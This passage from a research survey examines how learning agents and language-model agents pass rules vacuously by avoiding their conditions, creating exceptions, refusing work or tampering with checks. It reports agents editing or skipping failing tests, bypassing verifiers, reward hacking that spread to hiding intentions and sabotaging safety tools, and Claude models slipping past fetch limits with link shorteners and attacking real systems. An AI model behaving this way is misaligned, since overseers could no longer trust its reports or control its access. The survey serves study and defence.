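The sparse reward nevertheless raised the share of avoiders from 57% to 88%, even though both routes earn the full amount. A plausible explanation is that the route around the activation square is easier to discover. Early in training, when the learner moves largely at random, a run that crosses the activation square and reaches the goal earns nothing unless it also happens to cross the reset square. A run that misses the activation square only has to reach the goal. Once the learner has found a route that earns the full reward, switching to another would not increase its reward. The shaped reward gives feedback along the way, so the learner depends less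 on lucky runs, which would explain why the shaped policies split almost evenly.

Bacchiani repeated the experiment with rewards ten times larger and ten times smaller, another learning algorithm, and other training settings, and argues that the result is therefore hard to dismiss as an accident of one configuration. The experiment still used only one map, with an optional duty added for the purpose. It is good evidence that a reward can push a learner towards vacuous satisfaction even when compliance has no added disadvantage, but it doesn't show how often this happens elsewhere.

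### Avoidance that the rule did not cause

In Taxi, another standard exercise, the agent picks up a passenger and drops them off. Bacchiani added a rule that a taxi that enters a maintenance-warning situation must later visit a maintenance location. With five seeds for each reward scheme and 22 steps per run, all 15 policies avoided the warning, so the duty to visit never applied.

The Taxi result is weaker evidence of avoidance than the FrozenLake result, although it looks stronger. The five task-only policies also avoided the warning, even though their reward didn't depend on the rule, most likely because the warning wasn't on a good route for the passenger. Bacchiani concludes that the environment determined the clause's role, but gives no environmental floor for Taxi, so it is unclear whether a policy could have entered the warning and still finished the job in time.

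Two versions of OfficeWorld, in which an agent delivers coffee and mail, show other ways a learner can leave part of a formula untested. In one, every policy avoided the decorations it was not supposed to touch, because the map had a free route around them. In the other, the agent could collect the coffee and the mail in either order, and about half the policies chose each order, leaving the other untested. The reward scheme did not clearly affect which order they chose.

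A simulated water tank gives the opposite result. Its controller must repeatedly switch between two modes to keep the water within bounds, and a rule sets how long it must stay in a mode after each switch. The controllers trained on the formula therefore triggered the rule in normal operation, and their vacuity score was 0. This suggests that the risk of vacuous passes can be judged before training by checking whether the task can succeed without triggering the rule, since if it can't, a learner that performs the task will test the rule.

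Vacuity is also irrelevant when a learner can't satisfy the formula at all. On two harder grids, where the agent had to visit colours in a set order, none of the task-only or sparse runs produced a policy that satisfied the formula, while all of the shaped runs did (28 on one grid and 11 on the other).

All these worlds are small enough for a computer to list every situation, so Bacchiani can calculate floors and optimal policies exactly. For larger systems, an auditor could still estimate a vacuity score from a sample of runs but would have to approximate the floor, which would make any claim that the environment forced the avoidance less certain.

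### Why weakening a rule and retraining can mislead

An obvious way to find out whether a clause influenced training is to weaken it, retrain, and compare the policies. Bacchiani proves a theorem about why this can mislead. Suppose that every run satisfying a stronger formula also satisfies a weaker one, and that some policy always satisfies the stronger one. The argument is then short:

1. The policy always satisfies the weaker formula as well.
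2. No policy can earn more sparse reward than one that always satisfies the formula.
3. The policy is therefore optimal under both formulas.

The same holds for the study's shaped reward. Its adjustments during a run cancel out by the end, except for an amount that depends on the starting point and on whether the run satisfied the formula, so they don't change which policies are best.

On the frozen lake, the weaker formula might drop the duty to reset. The route through the activation square and the route around it both earn full reward before and after this change, so if one training run produced the first route and the next produced the second, the learner might only have broken a tie differently. Conversely, two runs could produce the same policy even if the clause had affected how the learner found it.

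Bacchiani goes further and attributes a difference between the two trainings to which policy the learner happened to settle on, rather than to the change. That seems right for a single pair of runs but too strong for a large sample. The sparse and shaped rewards have the same optimal policies, yet over 50 seeds they produced quite different shares of avoiders. If the weaker and stronger formulas differed as consistently, that would likewise be an effect of the clause on learning, even if the clause only influenced which of several equally good routes the learner chose.

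Weakening can also fail simply because the altered formula doesn't isolate one part. Bacchiani examined 4,526 parts of 173 published specifications, and only 631 (14%) passed an automatic screen. The most common problem, affecting 3,482 parts, was that weakening one part gave the same formula as weakening another, so a comparison couldn't show which part mattered.

To check that the influence of training can be measured at all, Bacchiani trained learners on two incompatible objectives, one requiring a visit to the activation square and the other forbidding it. All 50 learners in each group met their own objective, and the squares the two groups visited differed far more than chance would explain (p = 0.0005). This is reassuring about the measuring method, but a difference was to be expected because one group was rewarded for visiting the square.

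### When avoiding a condition pays

On the frozen lake, avoidance and compliance earned the same reward. Bacchiani also tested a case where complying lowers the agent's reward, using a small world from DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of test problems. A supervisor sometimes interrupts the agent on its way to a goal, and the agent can press a button that disables the interruption. When only the task mattered, the agent pressed the button in 47 of 50 training runs, which prevented the condition "the supervisor interrupts" from arising.

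An unconditional rule against pressing the button fixed this. When the reward depended on reaching the goal without pressing the button, none of the 100 policies trained under the sparse and shaped schemes pressed it. They reached the goal in only half of their runs, the best result possible without disabling the interruption. A designer who knows how an agent could prevent a rule's condition from arising can therefore sometimes forbid that action directly.

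The reward can also encourage an agent to avoid the conditions that trigger a rule. Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives the example of a car that must stop if pedestrians are at a crossing. If the car earns a reward at every moment when this conditional is true, it earns rewards whenever no pedestrians are around. It may then learn to prolong its journey instead of reaching its destination.

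Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) saw learners get stuck in cycles for this reason when they tested the *restraining bolt*, a method that adds rewards for satisfying formulas to an agent's ordinary reward. Their paper, *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, works through a small example in which no size of reward gives the right behaviour.

A merchant earns 50 points for each resource gathered and 100 for each one delivered to market. The rule is that the merchant must not take wood from trees, and the bolt pays r points for every step on which the rule holds. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9. Two conditions have to be met:

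- **Leaving the tree alone must beat cutting it.** Cutting earns 50 points at once and 100 on delivery six steps later, so r must exceed 50 + 100 × 0.9⁶, or about 103.1.
- **Finishing the trip must beat lingering.** In an area held by bandits, the merchant can make up to 15 futile attempts to escape and collect r for each, because it isn't cutting wood. For the trip to be worth more, r must be below about 60.0.

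No number is both above 103.1 and below 60.0. The merchant either cuts the tree or wastes its time among the bandits.

To fix this, the researchers penalize the merchant for violations instead of rewarding it for compliance. Steps on which the rule doesn't apply then earn nothing, so the merchant has no incentive to linger. But it can still escape the penalty by avoiding the condition that triggers the rule, and it has an incentive to do so if complying would sacrifice a lot of reward.

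Something like this may have happened in a larger experiment. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler trained neural networks to play Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. One version had two conflicting rules. Pac-Man should never eat a ghost, but had to eat one before its score reached 100. A game could therefore satisfy both rules only if the score stayed below 100.

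With one learning algorithm, PPO, Pac-Man ate about one ghost per game and won 82% of its games. With another, DQN, it ate a ghost in at most 9% of games and reached 100 points without having eaten one in 41%. In the remaining games, about half of the total, its score must have stayed below 100. Its average score with DQN was 44, and it won only 18% of its games, compared with 93% when the only rule was not to eat ghosts.

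The researchers say that DQN had difficulty with the conflict. The figures are also consistent with an agent that had learned to keep its score low, but they don't distinguish games in which Pac-Man stalled from games in which a ghost caught it early, so this is only a possibility worth checking.

### Creating an exception on purpose

A learner can also escape a rule by bringing about an exception to it. Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues call this *norm avoidance* when the agent uses the exception to get round a norm's purpose without directly violating the norm (*Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Alcaraz met the problem in tests of a learning agent and developed the idea further in a doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026).

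The thesis traces the discussion to work in the 1990s on *deontic logic*, the logic of obligations and permissions. The logicians Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot imagined rules for holiday cottages. The rules forbid fences, require any fence that goes up anyway to be white, and allow a fence if the cottage is by the sea. Owners can't move their cottages to the coast, so the exception is hard to abuse. If the exception were for owners with dogs instead, an owner could get a dog just to be allowed a fence.

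Some people did something similar during the COVID-19 lockdowns. Dog adoptions rose, and Alcaraz cites research attributing the rise partly to a wish to get around the restrictions on going outside. A law that stopped these people from adopting would also stop genuine dog lovers, who behave in exactly the same way.

In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) tested a "vegan" Pac-Man, a learner that must not eat ghosts, along with versions that allow exceptions. Alcaraz discusses a self-defence exception, under which Pac-Man may eat an orange ghost if it is next to one. Because eating ghosts earns extra points, this gives Pac-Man a reason to seek out the danger that the exception was meant to protect it from. The exception is also much broader than it looks, because Pac-Man generally has to be next to a ghost before eating it.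 Limiting the exception to cases where Pac-Man can't escape would help, although a learner could still walk into a dead end on purpose.

### Responsibility for the exception

To define norm avoidance, Alcaraz separates three events that ordinary language tends to run together:

- An exception *defeats* a norm when it stops the norm from binding.
- An agent fails to *comply* when it does what the norm forbids, whether or not an exception applies.
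- An agent *violates* a norm when it fails to comply and no exception applies.

Norm avoidance is a failure to comply with a defeated norm, without a good excuse. The definition recognises two excuses. One is that something other than the agent defeated the norm, and the agent had no compliant way to reach its goal. The other is that the agent defeated the norm while pursuing some other goal in a compliant way, and couldn't have reached that goal without defeating it. (Read literally, the definition requires both excuses at once, but the thesis's own examples accept either.)

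The definition depends on whether the agent is *responsible* for the defeat, meaning that it chose an action that made defeat more likely than some other available action would have. A tram is responsible for being late if it delayed unnecessarily, but a car that finds the road blocked isn't responsible for the exception this creates. The advantage of this test is that a learner can estimate responsibility from experience, without anyone having to work out what the agent intended.

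### Three remedies and where they fail

Alcaraz proposes three methods that rank actions *lexicographically*, meaning that the agent compares actions on the most important criterion and uses the next one only to break ties.

- **Lex** minimises violations, then non-compliance with norms that the agent itself defeated, and then maximises reward.
- **Lex-C** uses the same first two criteria. Before it considers reward, it maximises the number of goals reached and then minimises all remaining non-compliance.
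- **Lex-O** works like Lex-C but excuses the agent if it defeated the norm on the way to another goal that it was pursuing compliantly.

The thesis compares them with an agent that only maximises reward. Three of its six cases bring out the differences.

| Case | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car may use the pavement if the road is blocked, but a detour exists | Uses the pavement | Uses the pavement | Takes the detour | Takes the detour |
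| A tram may speed only if it is late | Waits for more passengers, then speeds | Leaves on time | Leaves on time | Leaves on time |
| A household may buy extra energy only if it has used less than its best amount from a shared pool, and it can share energy with neighbours | Buys in breach of the rule | Shares but doesn't buy | Shares but doesn't buy | Shares and buys |

The tram example is the clearest case of norm avoidance, and all three methods prevent it. Waiting makes lateness more likely, so an agent that waits is responsible for the exception, and speeding then counts against it.

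Lex fails in the blocked-road case. The car didn't cause the blockage, so driving on the pavement is not a violation and the car is not responsible for it. Lex then compares the routes by reward and picks the shorter one, along the pavement. Lex-C does better by taking the detour, which reaches the same goal with less non-compliance.

In the energy case, sharing with the neighbours reduces what the household uses, which lifts the ban on buying. Under Lex and Lex-C, the household counts as responsible for this and can't buy. Alcaraz considers that a mistake, since the household had a good reason to share. Lex-O permits the purchase because sharing is a goal in its own right. A designer who thinks the household should share without profiting from the exception can use Lex-C.

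By the thesis's standard, the reward-only agent is right in one of the six cases, Lex in four, Lex-C in five and Lex-O in all six. Lex-O still isn't safe in general, because it relies on the designer's list of goals, and any goal on that list can become an excuse. Suppose the tram's designer lists "serve the passengers who are waiting" as a separate goal, and the tram has no lawful way to make up the lost time. Lex-O would then let the tram wait and speed afterwards, which all three methods prevented before that goal was listed separately.

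The six cases are also tiny worlds without randomness, and their correct answers come from the same thesis that proposes the methods. Strict rankings cause problems when outcomes are uncertain. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler describe a self-driving car whose highest priority is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of a collision, so the car stays in the garage. They prefer to weigh rules against each other, so that a large gain on a lesser rule can justify a slightly higher risk of breaking a more important one. Alcaraz suggests a tolerance margin for each criterion, which would have a similar effect. Neither change would catch two agents that each create the exception the other needs, which the thesis leaves as an open problem.

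### When the rule-maker wants the condition avoided

Rule-makers often want agents to avoid a rule's condition. One of the cottage rules requires any fence to be white, but under those rules an inland cottage should ideally have no fence. Logicians call the white-fence rule a *contrary-to-duty* obligation because it applies only after somebody has broken another rule.

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan trained their merchant on a pair of rules like this. It had to keep out of dangerous areas, and if bandits attacked it in one, it had to hand over its goods instead of fighting. The penalty was 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over the goods under attack. The researchers made the first dangerous area unavoidable, and the merchant handed over its goods there. It chose to go around the second, although the dangerous route offered more resources. The rule about handing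 over goods therefore never applied again, as the researchers wanted. If they had not forced the merchant through the first area, they would not have known whether it would obey that rule.

Bacchiani recommends that when two policies perform equally well, engineers should prefer the less vacuous one or retrain towards it, and should add tests that force the condition to occur. The advice about tests seems sound in nearly every case, but whether to prefer the less vacuous policy depends on what the condition represents. If stepping on the activation square represents spilling a chemical, and resetting represents cleaning it up, the policy that avoids the square is clearly better. But if activation represents accepting a patient, and resetting represents arranging follow-up care, a policy that never accepts patients is useless.

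A designer can sort these cases by asking whether it would be good if the condition never arose. It would be good if chemical spills never happened, so the designer can teach the learner to avoid them with a small fine for the spill itself, like the merchant's fine of 5. But people need answers to questions about medicine doses, so the learner shouldn't avoid those questions, and the reward also has to include something for answering them.

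## Whether language-model agents keep rules from applying

A language-model agent has more ways to get around a rule than an agent on a grid that avoids a square. It can refuse the job, edit the files that a check reads, or change the facts that decide whether an exception holds. Reports often use "gaming" for all of these and for plain rule-breaking.

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair its billing software. All the tests must pass, and the agent must get a person's approval before changing customer records, unless the records are in a practice copy.

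| Behaviour | What the agent might do | What the check finds |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a rule | Change real records without asking | An unapproved change |
| Doing nothing | Decline the job | No unapproved changes |
| Removing or bypassing what a check examines | Mark the failing test as one to skip | No failing tests |
| Bringing about an exemption | Relabel the real records as a practice copy, then change them | No change that needed approval |

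Only rule-breaking produces a violation that an accurate overseer can find. The other behaviours can produce vacuous passes even if the overseer applies every rule exactly as written. The two can also overlap, as when the company has told the agent to leave the tests alone and the agent skips one, which breaks the instruction and makes the pass on the tests vacuous.

An agent may do any of these things because training rewarded the behavior, because the agent worked out that it would help in the situation, or by accident. Tests of finished models can often rule out accident, but they rarely separate the other two explanations, since a habit learned in training can still depend on the situation.

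### Harm and inaction in software projects

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured both rule-breaking and inaction. It tested 13 models on 716 tasks in realistic software projects, where the agent's commands had lasting effects inside a sealed environment. Some projects contained malicious instructions, and some offered a risky shortcut beside a safe route. In others, a note or setting made the obvious action unsafe. For example, resetting a database is routine on a developer's machine but disastrous on a live system.

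The researchers credit a refusal only when it was justified. If they had counted all runs without a violation as successes, an agent that refused every task would have got a perfect score. When a safe way to do the task existed, they label the refusal "incapable", as they do failed attempts, and leave both out of the harmful violation rate. That rate ranged from 54.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 84.7% for DeepSeek-R1.

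Leaving out inaction changes some comparisons a lot. The published rates imply that DeepSeek-V3 caused harm in about 54% of all its runs and the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 in about 69%, so the older model looks 15 percentage points safer. But DeepSeek-V3 was incapable in 26.1% of its runs, against 13.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2. When those runs are excluded, the harm rates are 72.4% and 79.6%, and the gap is about half as large.

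This scoring has the same weakness as dropping inapplicable criteria from a rubric. A model could lower its rate by failing at the tasks it would otherwise handle dangerously, so readers need to consider the rate alongside the incapability figure, which Hu and colleagues also report.

Much of the inaction was probably not deliberate. When the researchers reran 100 of the tasks with two other pieces of agent software, the average incapability rate rose from 11.3% to 22.1% with one and 20.9% with the other, while the harm rate barely changed. The models were the same, so the increase came from the software. It is unclear how much of the rest was deliberate, because the "incapability" label covers both failures and unnecessary refusals.

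Most of the harm doesn't look like gaming either. The largest cause was the agent misunderstanding the task (47.7%). Harm was most common (82.5%) where the agent had to discover a warning in the project, which suggests that agents often break rules because they don't notice or act on the facts that make the rules apply.

Developers can also account for inaction separately when they train agents. *FrogNano* (2026), on training a small coding agent, doesn't count an empty submission as cheating, because it usually means that the agent lacked the ability, ran out of time or used the wrong format. It still tracks empty submissions, since a change in their number during training can distort other comparisons. The reward in *V-Rubrics* (2026) gives partial credit only for things a response must contain. Falling into a listed pitfall cancels that credit, but avoiding one earns nothing, so an empty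 response gets no credit.

### Altered and skipped tests

The best evidence on agents that tamper with checks comes from Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered the tests for existing programming tasks so that no honest solution could pass, either by making one test expect a wrong answer or by making two tests contradict each other. The agents could edit the tests, but the researchers told them not to and told them to put the written specification first.

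GPT-5 passed 76% of realistic software repair tasks with one wrong test and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed 2.9% of short programming puzzles with one wrong test.

Some of these passes were not vacuous. In these cases, the agent wrote code that recognised the test and returned the required answer. The test still ran and checked that answer, even if the code was useless for anything else. Editing the test is different because it removes or changes what the check examines. Returning an object that counts as equal to everything is also different, and resembles the self-attestation that Bhardwaj and colleagues found in their harness. GPT-5 and o3 used a mixture of methods, while Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited tests in more than 79% of the cases where they cheated. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on about half of the contradictory repair tasks, so it edited tests in roughly 40%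 or more of those tasks.

Some of those edits may have left good code behind. If a test expects the wrong answer, correcting it makes it match the specification. The researchers reasonably count this as cheating because the agent disobeyed an explicit instruction, but correcting a wrong test is different from hiding a failure.

Instructions and the option to flag a problem had a large effect on cheating. On the contradictory puzzles, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under the loosest instructions to 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop and explain any faulty test. On the repair tasks, letting agents stop and flag the problem for a person cut the rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, though it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. An agent that can only pass or fail has a reason to force a pass when the requirement is impossible, and letting it flag the problem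 weakens that reason.

The agents probably didn't cheat by accident, since they had clear instructions and saw which tests failed. But Zhong and colleagues tested finished models, so they can't tell whether training caused the tendency to cheat. *EvilGenie* (2025) found cheating far more common on ambiguous problems than on clear ones, although it had only nine ambiguous problems. It found no significant trend over time, but leaves open the possibility that models are shifting their cheating to harder tasks as they improve.

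Deciding which skipped tests count as tampering can also take judgement. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists added skips alongside weakened tests. In one of its cases, an agent working on a web browser reasoned about a marker that would skip tests on versions of a component where a feature didn't work. Programmers often skip tests for that reason, but the marker also lets the agent decide when the test applies. *FrogNano* counts skips that an agent adds to the project's existing tests and ignores those in the agent's own scratch tests.

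### Making verifiers harder to bypass

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how many checks an agent could bypass if it tried. They told three models to pass 1,860 tasks without doing the work and without seeing the verifier's code. The models succeeded on 409 tasks (22%). In one, the verifier searched a file for a required setting, and the agent added the setting as a comment, which has no effect.

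Since the researchers asked for cheating, this is a measure of opportunity. It doesn't show how often an agent would cheat unprompted.

As a remedy, the researchers first move the verifier to a separate environment, which receives only the output files that the task calls for. Then one model looks for a way to cheat and another repairs the weakness, over many rounds. A repair must pass a review, accept earlier honest solutions, and let a fresh attempt at the task succeed. The researchers tested the result on 102 tasks with Claude Opus 5, a stronger model than the ones that made the repairs.

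| State of the tasks | Ordinary attempts that passed | Successful attacks without hints | Successful attacks with the verifier's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Verifier separated | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| After repeated repairs | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

In one task, a single repair wasn't enough. At first, the agent could replace the real tests with its own. After the researchers' system blocked that, new attacks interfered with the comparison function, and later ones skipped tests or ended the run early. The system eventually required every test to run to completion, much as Jeon's repaired release gate requires every case to run.

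The safeguards on repairs also mattered. Without them, the success rate of attacks with the verifier's code fell further, to 57.5%, but only 71.2% of ordinary attempts passed. A verifier can therefore appear more secure because it rejects more work, including work from agents that completed the task.

Zeng and colleagues leave the effect on training to future work, but there is evidence that training can teach an agent to bypass checks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model documents describing ways to exploit known weaknesses in real coding environments, then trained it in those environments. One trick was to end the test run early with a signal of success. The run then passed vacuously, since no test had a chance to fail, and the reward reinforced the trick. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise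 Reward'*, the model also began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, which nobody had trained it to do. Because the model had already read about the tricks, the experiment is better evidence that training strengthens such behaviour than that an agent would discover it alone.

### Workarounds outside the laboratory

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models acted on real websites and servers in ways that nobody intended. The company groups them into four categories, not all of which involve keeping a rule from applying. Submitting a sensitive form, such as an invented tip to the police, is a plain breach, and so is exploiting a software flaw to run commands on somebody's server.

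The other two categories are closer to bypassing a check. Models reached data that was supposed to require a token or a fee, and they used link-shortening services to get around limits in their tool for fetching web pages. If such a tool filters requests by address, a shortened address can hide whatever would have triggered the limit, so the rule never matches and the tool records no violation.

Using a link shortener takes an extra step, so the models seem unlikely to have done it by accident. It is harder to say whether they learned such steps in training. Anthropic has extended its review to its reinforcement learning environments, which might help answer this.

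The account doesn't show how common the behaviour is. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the account omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed and the share of runs affected. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, and has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations while it confirms that new monitoring works.

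### Exemptions that an agent accepts or creates

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Because such tests allow attacks on practice targets, the false description worked like an exemption from the rule against attacking other people's computers.

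The models may have relied too readily on this exemption, though they didn't create it. When the researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. A sincere mistake about the simulation therefore can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic also notes that the models kept to the exercises they had been given and sometimes tried to stop.

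Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as the four incidents. Dividing four by 481 million would not give a meaningful incident rate, because most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to reach an outside system. The first stage of the search flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, for signs of internet access. An earlier search of 141,000 transcripts had overlooked a set with internet access, so the lack of findings from that set was not evidence that it contained no incidents. The fourth incident was later found there.

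No published study seems to have measured how often language-model agents bring about an exemption on purpose. Alcaraz's small worlds show that a learner will do this when the reward favours it, but they don't provide a rate for language models. Medicine has a large body of data on people doing this.

### How family doctors used exemptions

From 2004, the National Health Service in England paid family practices partly according to the share of eligible patients who met certain targets, such as a blood pressure below a set level. Doctors could *exception-report* a patient who, for example, refused treatment or couldn't tolerate a higher dose, which removed the patient from the calculation. This protected patients from treatment that didn't suit them, but it also let a practice remove patients who had missed a target. If 70 patients out of 100 meet a target, excluding ten of the others raises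 the score from 70% to about 78% (70 of 90).

Doran, Fullwood and colleagues (2008) examined 8,105 practices in *Exclusion of Patients from Pay-for-Performance Targets by English Physicians*. The median practice excluded 5.3% of patients in 2005–06. The researchers estimated that exclusions accounted for about 1.5% of the pay-for-performance scheme's cost, and they found little evidence of widespread gaming. In their study of the scheme's first year, about 1% of practices had excluded more than 15% of patients.

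These figures don't show how many exclusions were improper, because they are rates for whole practices, not reviews of individual decisions. Doctors excluded patients most often from targets on treatment and its results, and least often from targets on routine checks. Practices gaming the scheme would produce this pattern because treatment targets are harder to meet, but so would honest practices, since almost anyone can have their blood pressure measured while some patients can't take the drugs that lower it.

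The low rate is only mildly reassuring about AI agents, because doctors have professional duties and can lose their licence. The scheme also capped the payment for each target, so a practice that had reached the cap gained nothing by excluding more patients. Training rewards often have no cap, and training gives the agent the same choice many thousands of times.

### The missing test of training

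No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether training on a score that counts a rule as passed when it doesn't apply makes rules apply less often. Bacchiani shows that a reward can have this effect in a tiny world, the frozen lake. Mishra and colleagues checked their auditor and found that the opposite error was being exploited, in which a judge applied a rule too widely.

For language models, the closest evidence comes from *MetaRubric*, which trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on health questions, with a cheap model judging its answers against a rubric. The training reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger judges fell. This was partly due to what the paper calls *vacuous credit*, where a judge awards a criterion although the response lacks what the criterion requires. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a heart procedure and whether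 this depends on the region. The response should have asked where the patient lived but only said that guidelines vary, and the judge gave it the credit anyway.

The researchers then took 1,000 responses that had earned credit and deleted the required content. One judge, GPT-4o-mini, still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases where it had credited the full response, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When the researchers deleted only generic statements, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. GPT-4o-mini's rate was only 11 points lower when the required content was deleted than when generic statements were.

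This shows that a reward can fail to penalise an omission, but the criteria did apply, and the judge wrongly marked them as met. The researchers also didn't count how often each criterion applied before and after training, so the results can't show whether the model learned to keep any of them from applying.

A direct experiment could use the health chatbot and its conditional rules:

1. Clinicians read a large set of user messages and mark which rules a good answer would trigger. A user who needs a painkiller should get an answer that triggers the dose rule. This fixes the true applicability before any model responds.
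2. The researchers train copies of one model under two scoring conventions. Under one, a rule that an answer doesn't trigger counts as passed. Under the other, a rule that the clinicians marked earns credit only if the answer triggers it and meets its requirement. Both treat unmarked rules alike.
3. Before and after training, the models answer new messages that clinicians have marked in the same way. Readers who don't know which convention a model had record the rules that each answer triggers.
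4. The researchers compare the change in each rule's activation count, the number of answers that triggered it, between the two groups.

Suppose 1,000 of the new messages call for a dose, and the starting model states a dose in 600 of its answers. After training, the count is 450 under the first convention and 590 under the second. The difference of 140 is more than six times its standard error of about 22, so the choice of messages is very unlikely to explain it. But training runs also vary, so the researchers would need several for each convention.

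A fall in the number of times a rule applies could have other causes, such as a general drift towards shorter answers. But avoiding a rule helps the model most where it is likely to break that rule, so if the model has learned avoidance, the count should fall most for the rules that the starting model followed least often. If the count falls just as much for rules that the starting model nearly always followed, learned avoidance is a poor explanation. The researchers should also count refusals and empty answers separately.

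Rules that depend only on the user's message, such as the one about answering in Spanish, would be another control. If the automatic judge finds such a rule inapplicable more often over time but the human readers don't, the model has learned to write answers that mislead the judge. *MetaRubric* is already useful for such controls because it pairs each prompt with a version that changes one fact and records whether this changes a criterion's applicability.

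The experiment would also need rules that the starting model often breaks. Otherwise, a steady activation count would be weak evidence that the scoring convention is safe.

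## Verdicts, counts and tests that expose untested rules

The proposed experiment on the health chatbot needs a record of which rules each answer triggered. An overseer that reports only "pass" or "fail" doesn't keep one. Engineers who check hardware and software have ways to obtain such a record and to test a rule without waiting for it to apply.

### Verdicts beyond pass and fail

*Runtime verification* checks a system while it runs, usually by turning a formula in temporal logic into a small program called a *monitor*. The monitor sees only the trace so far, but the formula covers everything the system will ever do. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore give the monitor three verdicts:

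- **True**, if the formula will hold however the trace continues.
- **False**, if it will fail however the trace continues.
- **Inconclusive**, in all other cases.

Suppose a rule requires a user to log in at some point and forbids an agent from sending any email before then. The verdict becomes permanently false if the agent sends an email first, and permanently true if the user logs in first. Until then, a monitor with only two verdicts would have to report a pass or a failure too early. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, describe "inconclusive" as the absence of a truth value rather than a third truth value.

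The third verdict doesn't expose vacuous passes. The dose rule covers every conversation the chatbot will ever have, so no finite log can prove it true. One bad answer proves it false, and until then the verdict is inconclusive. A log with 500 properly answered dose questions therefore gets the same verdict as a log with no dose questions.

Splitting the inconclusive verdict doesn't help detect vacuous passes either. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart divide it into "possibly true" and "possibly false". If every request must eventually get an answer, the verdict is "possibly false" while a request is waiting and "possibly true" at all other times. They take "possibly true" to mean that the system has properly answered all requests so far. This is correct, but a trace without any requests gets the same verdict. Detecting a vacuous pass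 requires knowing whether the rule's condition has already arisen, and these verdicts concern what could still happen.

Inconclusive verdicts are also hard to combine. Before a log contains any messages, "a user will eventually ask about a dose" and "a user will eventually send a message about something else" are both inconclusive. But the next message must make one of them true, so "one or the other" is already true. Most other pairs of inconclusive statements stay inconclusive when joined with "or". The verdict on a combination therefore can't be calculated from the verdicts on its parts, as Amjad and colleagues explain. They instead track the set of traces that settles each part.

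A monitor may also lack the information it needs to reach a verdict. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds a verdict for cases where no continuation of the trace would let the monitor determine whether the formula is satisfied or violated. This verdict fits the user who claims to be a nurse, because a longer transcript wouldn't show whether the claim is true.

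For a rulebook, the most useful verdicts on each conversation are "kept", "broken", "not applicable" and "unable to determine". Software testers have a similar category, the skipped test, which most tools count separately from passes. Jeon's repaired release gate goes further and fails the build when it can't determine a result.

A skipped test is visible only if the skip is reported. Bhardwaj and colleagues had three test files that began by checking whether the computer offered security feature A or security feature B. Python stops evaluating "A or B" once it finds that A is true, so it never evaluated B on the developers' machines, and the tests still passed there after somebody removed B from the program. On systems without A, the files would have crashed while loading, and their tests would have been missing from the results instead of failing. A program that reads code without running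 it found the fault. A list of expected tests would also have revealed it on any system where the files crashed.

An overseer can also record a reason for each "not applicable", such as "no medicine mentioned". A reviewer could then search the conversations marked with that reason for numbers and for words such as "tablet" or "before bed". This would find the question about "white 500s" much faster than reading conversations at random.

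Recorded reasons can be unreliable and can expose private information. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict, and the judges in Shergadwala's study gave inconsistent reasons for consistent verdicts. The records that Bhardwaj and colleagues keep can include account names and fragments of the material under test. Their software has to remove these before it writes a record, because each record contains a digital fingerprint of the previous record and any later change would look like tampering.

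### Counting how often a rule applied

Chip designers routinely count how often their rules apply. In SystemVerilog, a language for designing and testing chips, an engineer can attach a *cover* statement to a rule. According to the *SystemVerilog Assertions Handbook, 4th Edition*, the results include how often the simulator attempted the rule, how often the rule succeeded, and how often it succeeded vacuously.

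If the dose rule had 10,000 attempts and 9,990 successes, 9,500 of them vacuous, then it applied 500 times and the chatbot broke it 10 times.

In a test report from OpenTitan, an open-source chip project, the simulator attempted all 1,020 assertions, which are the rules it checks. None failed, but 28 remained "uncovered", which a count of failures would not show. A reply in the engineers' forum thread *After first "pass" assertion does not fire unless a failure occurs* explains that tools typically count a conditional assertion as covered only once it has passed with its condition true. Some of the 28 may never have had their conditions met, while others may have been waiting for a result when the simulation ended.

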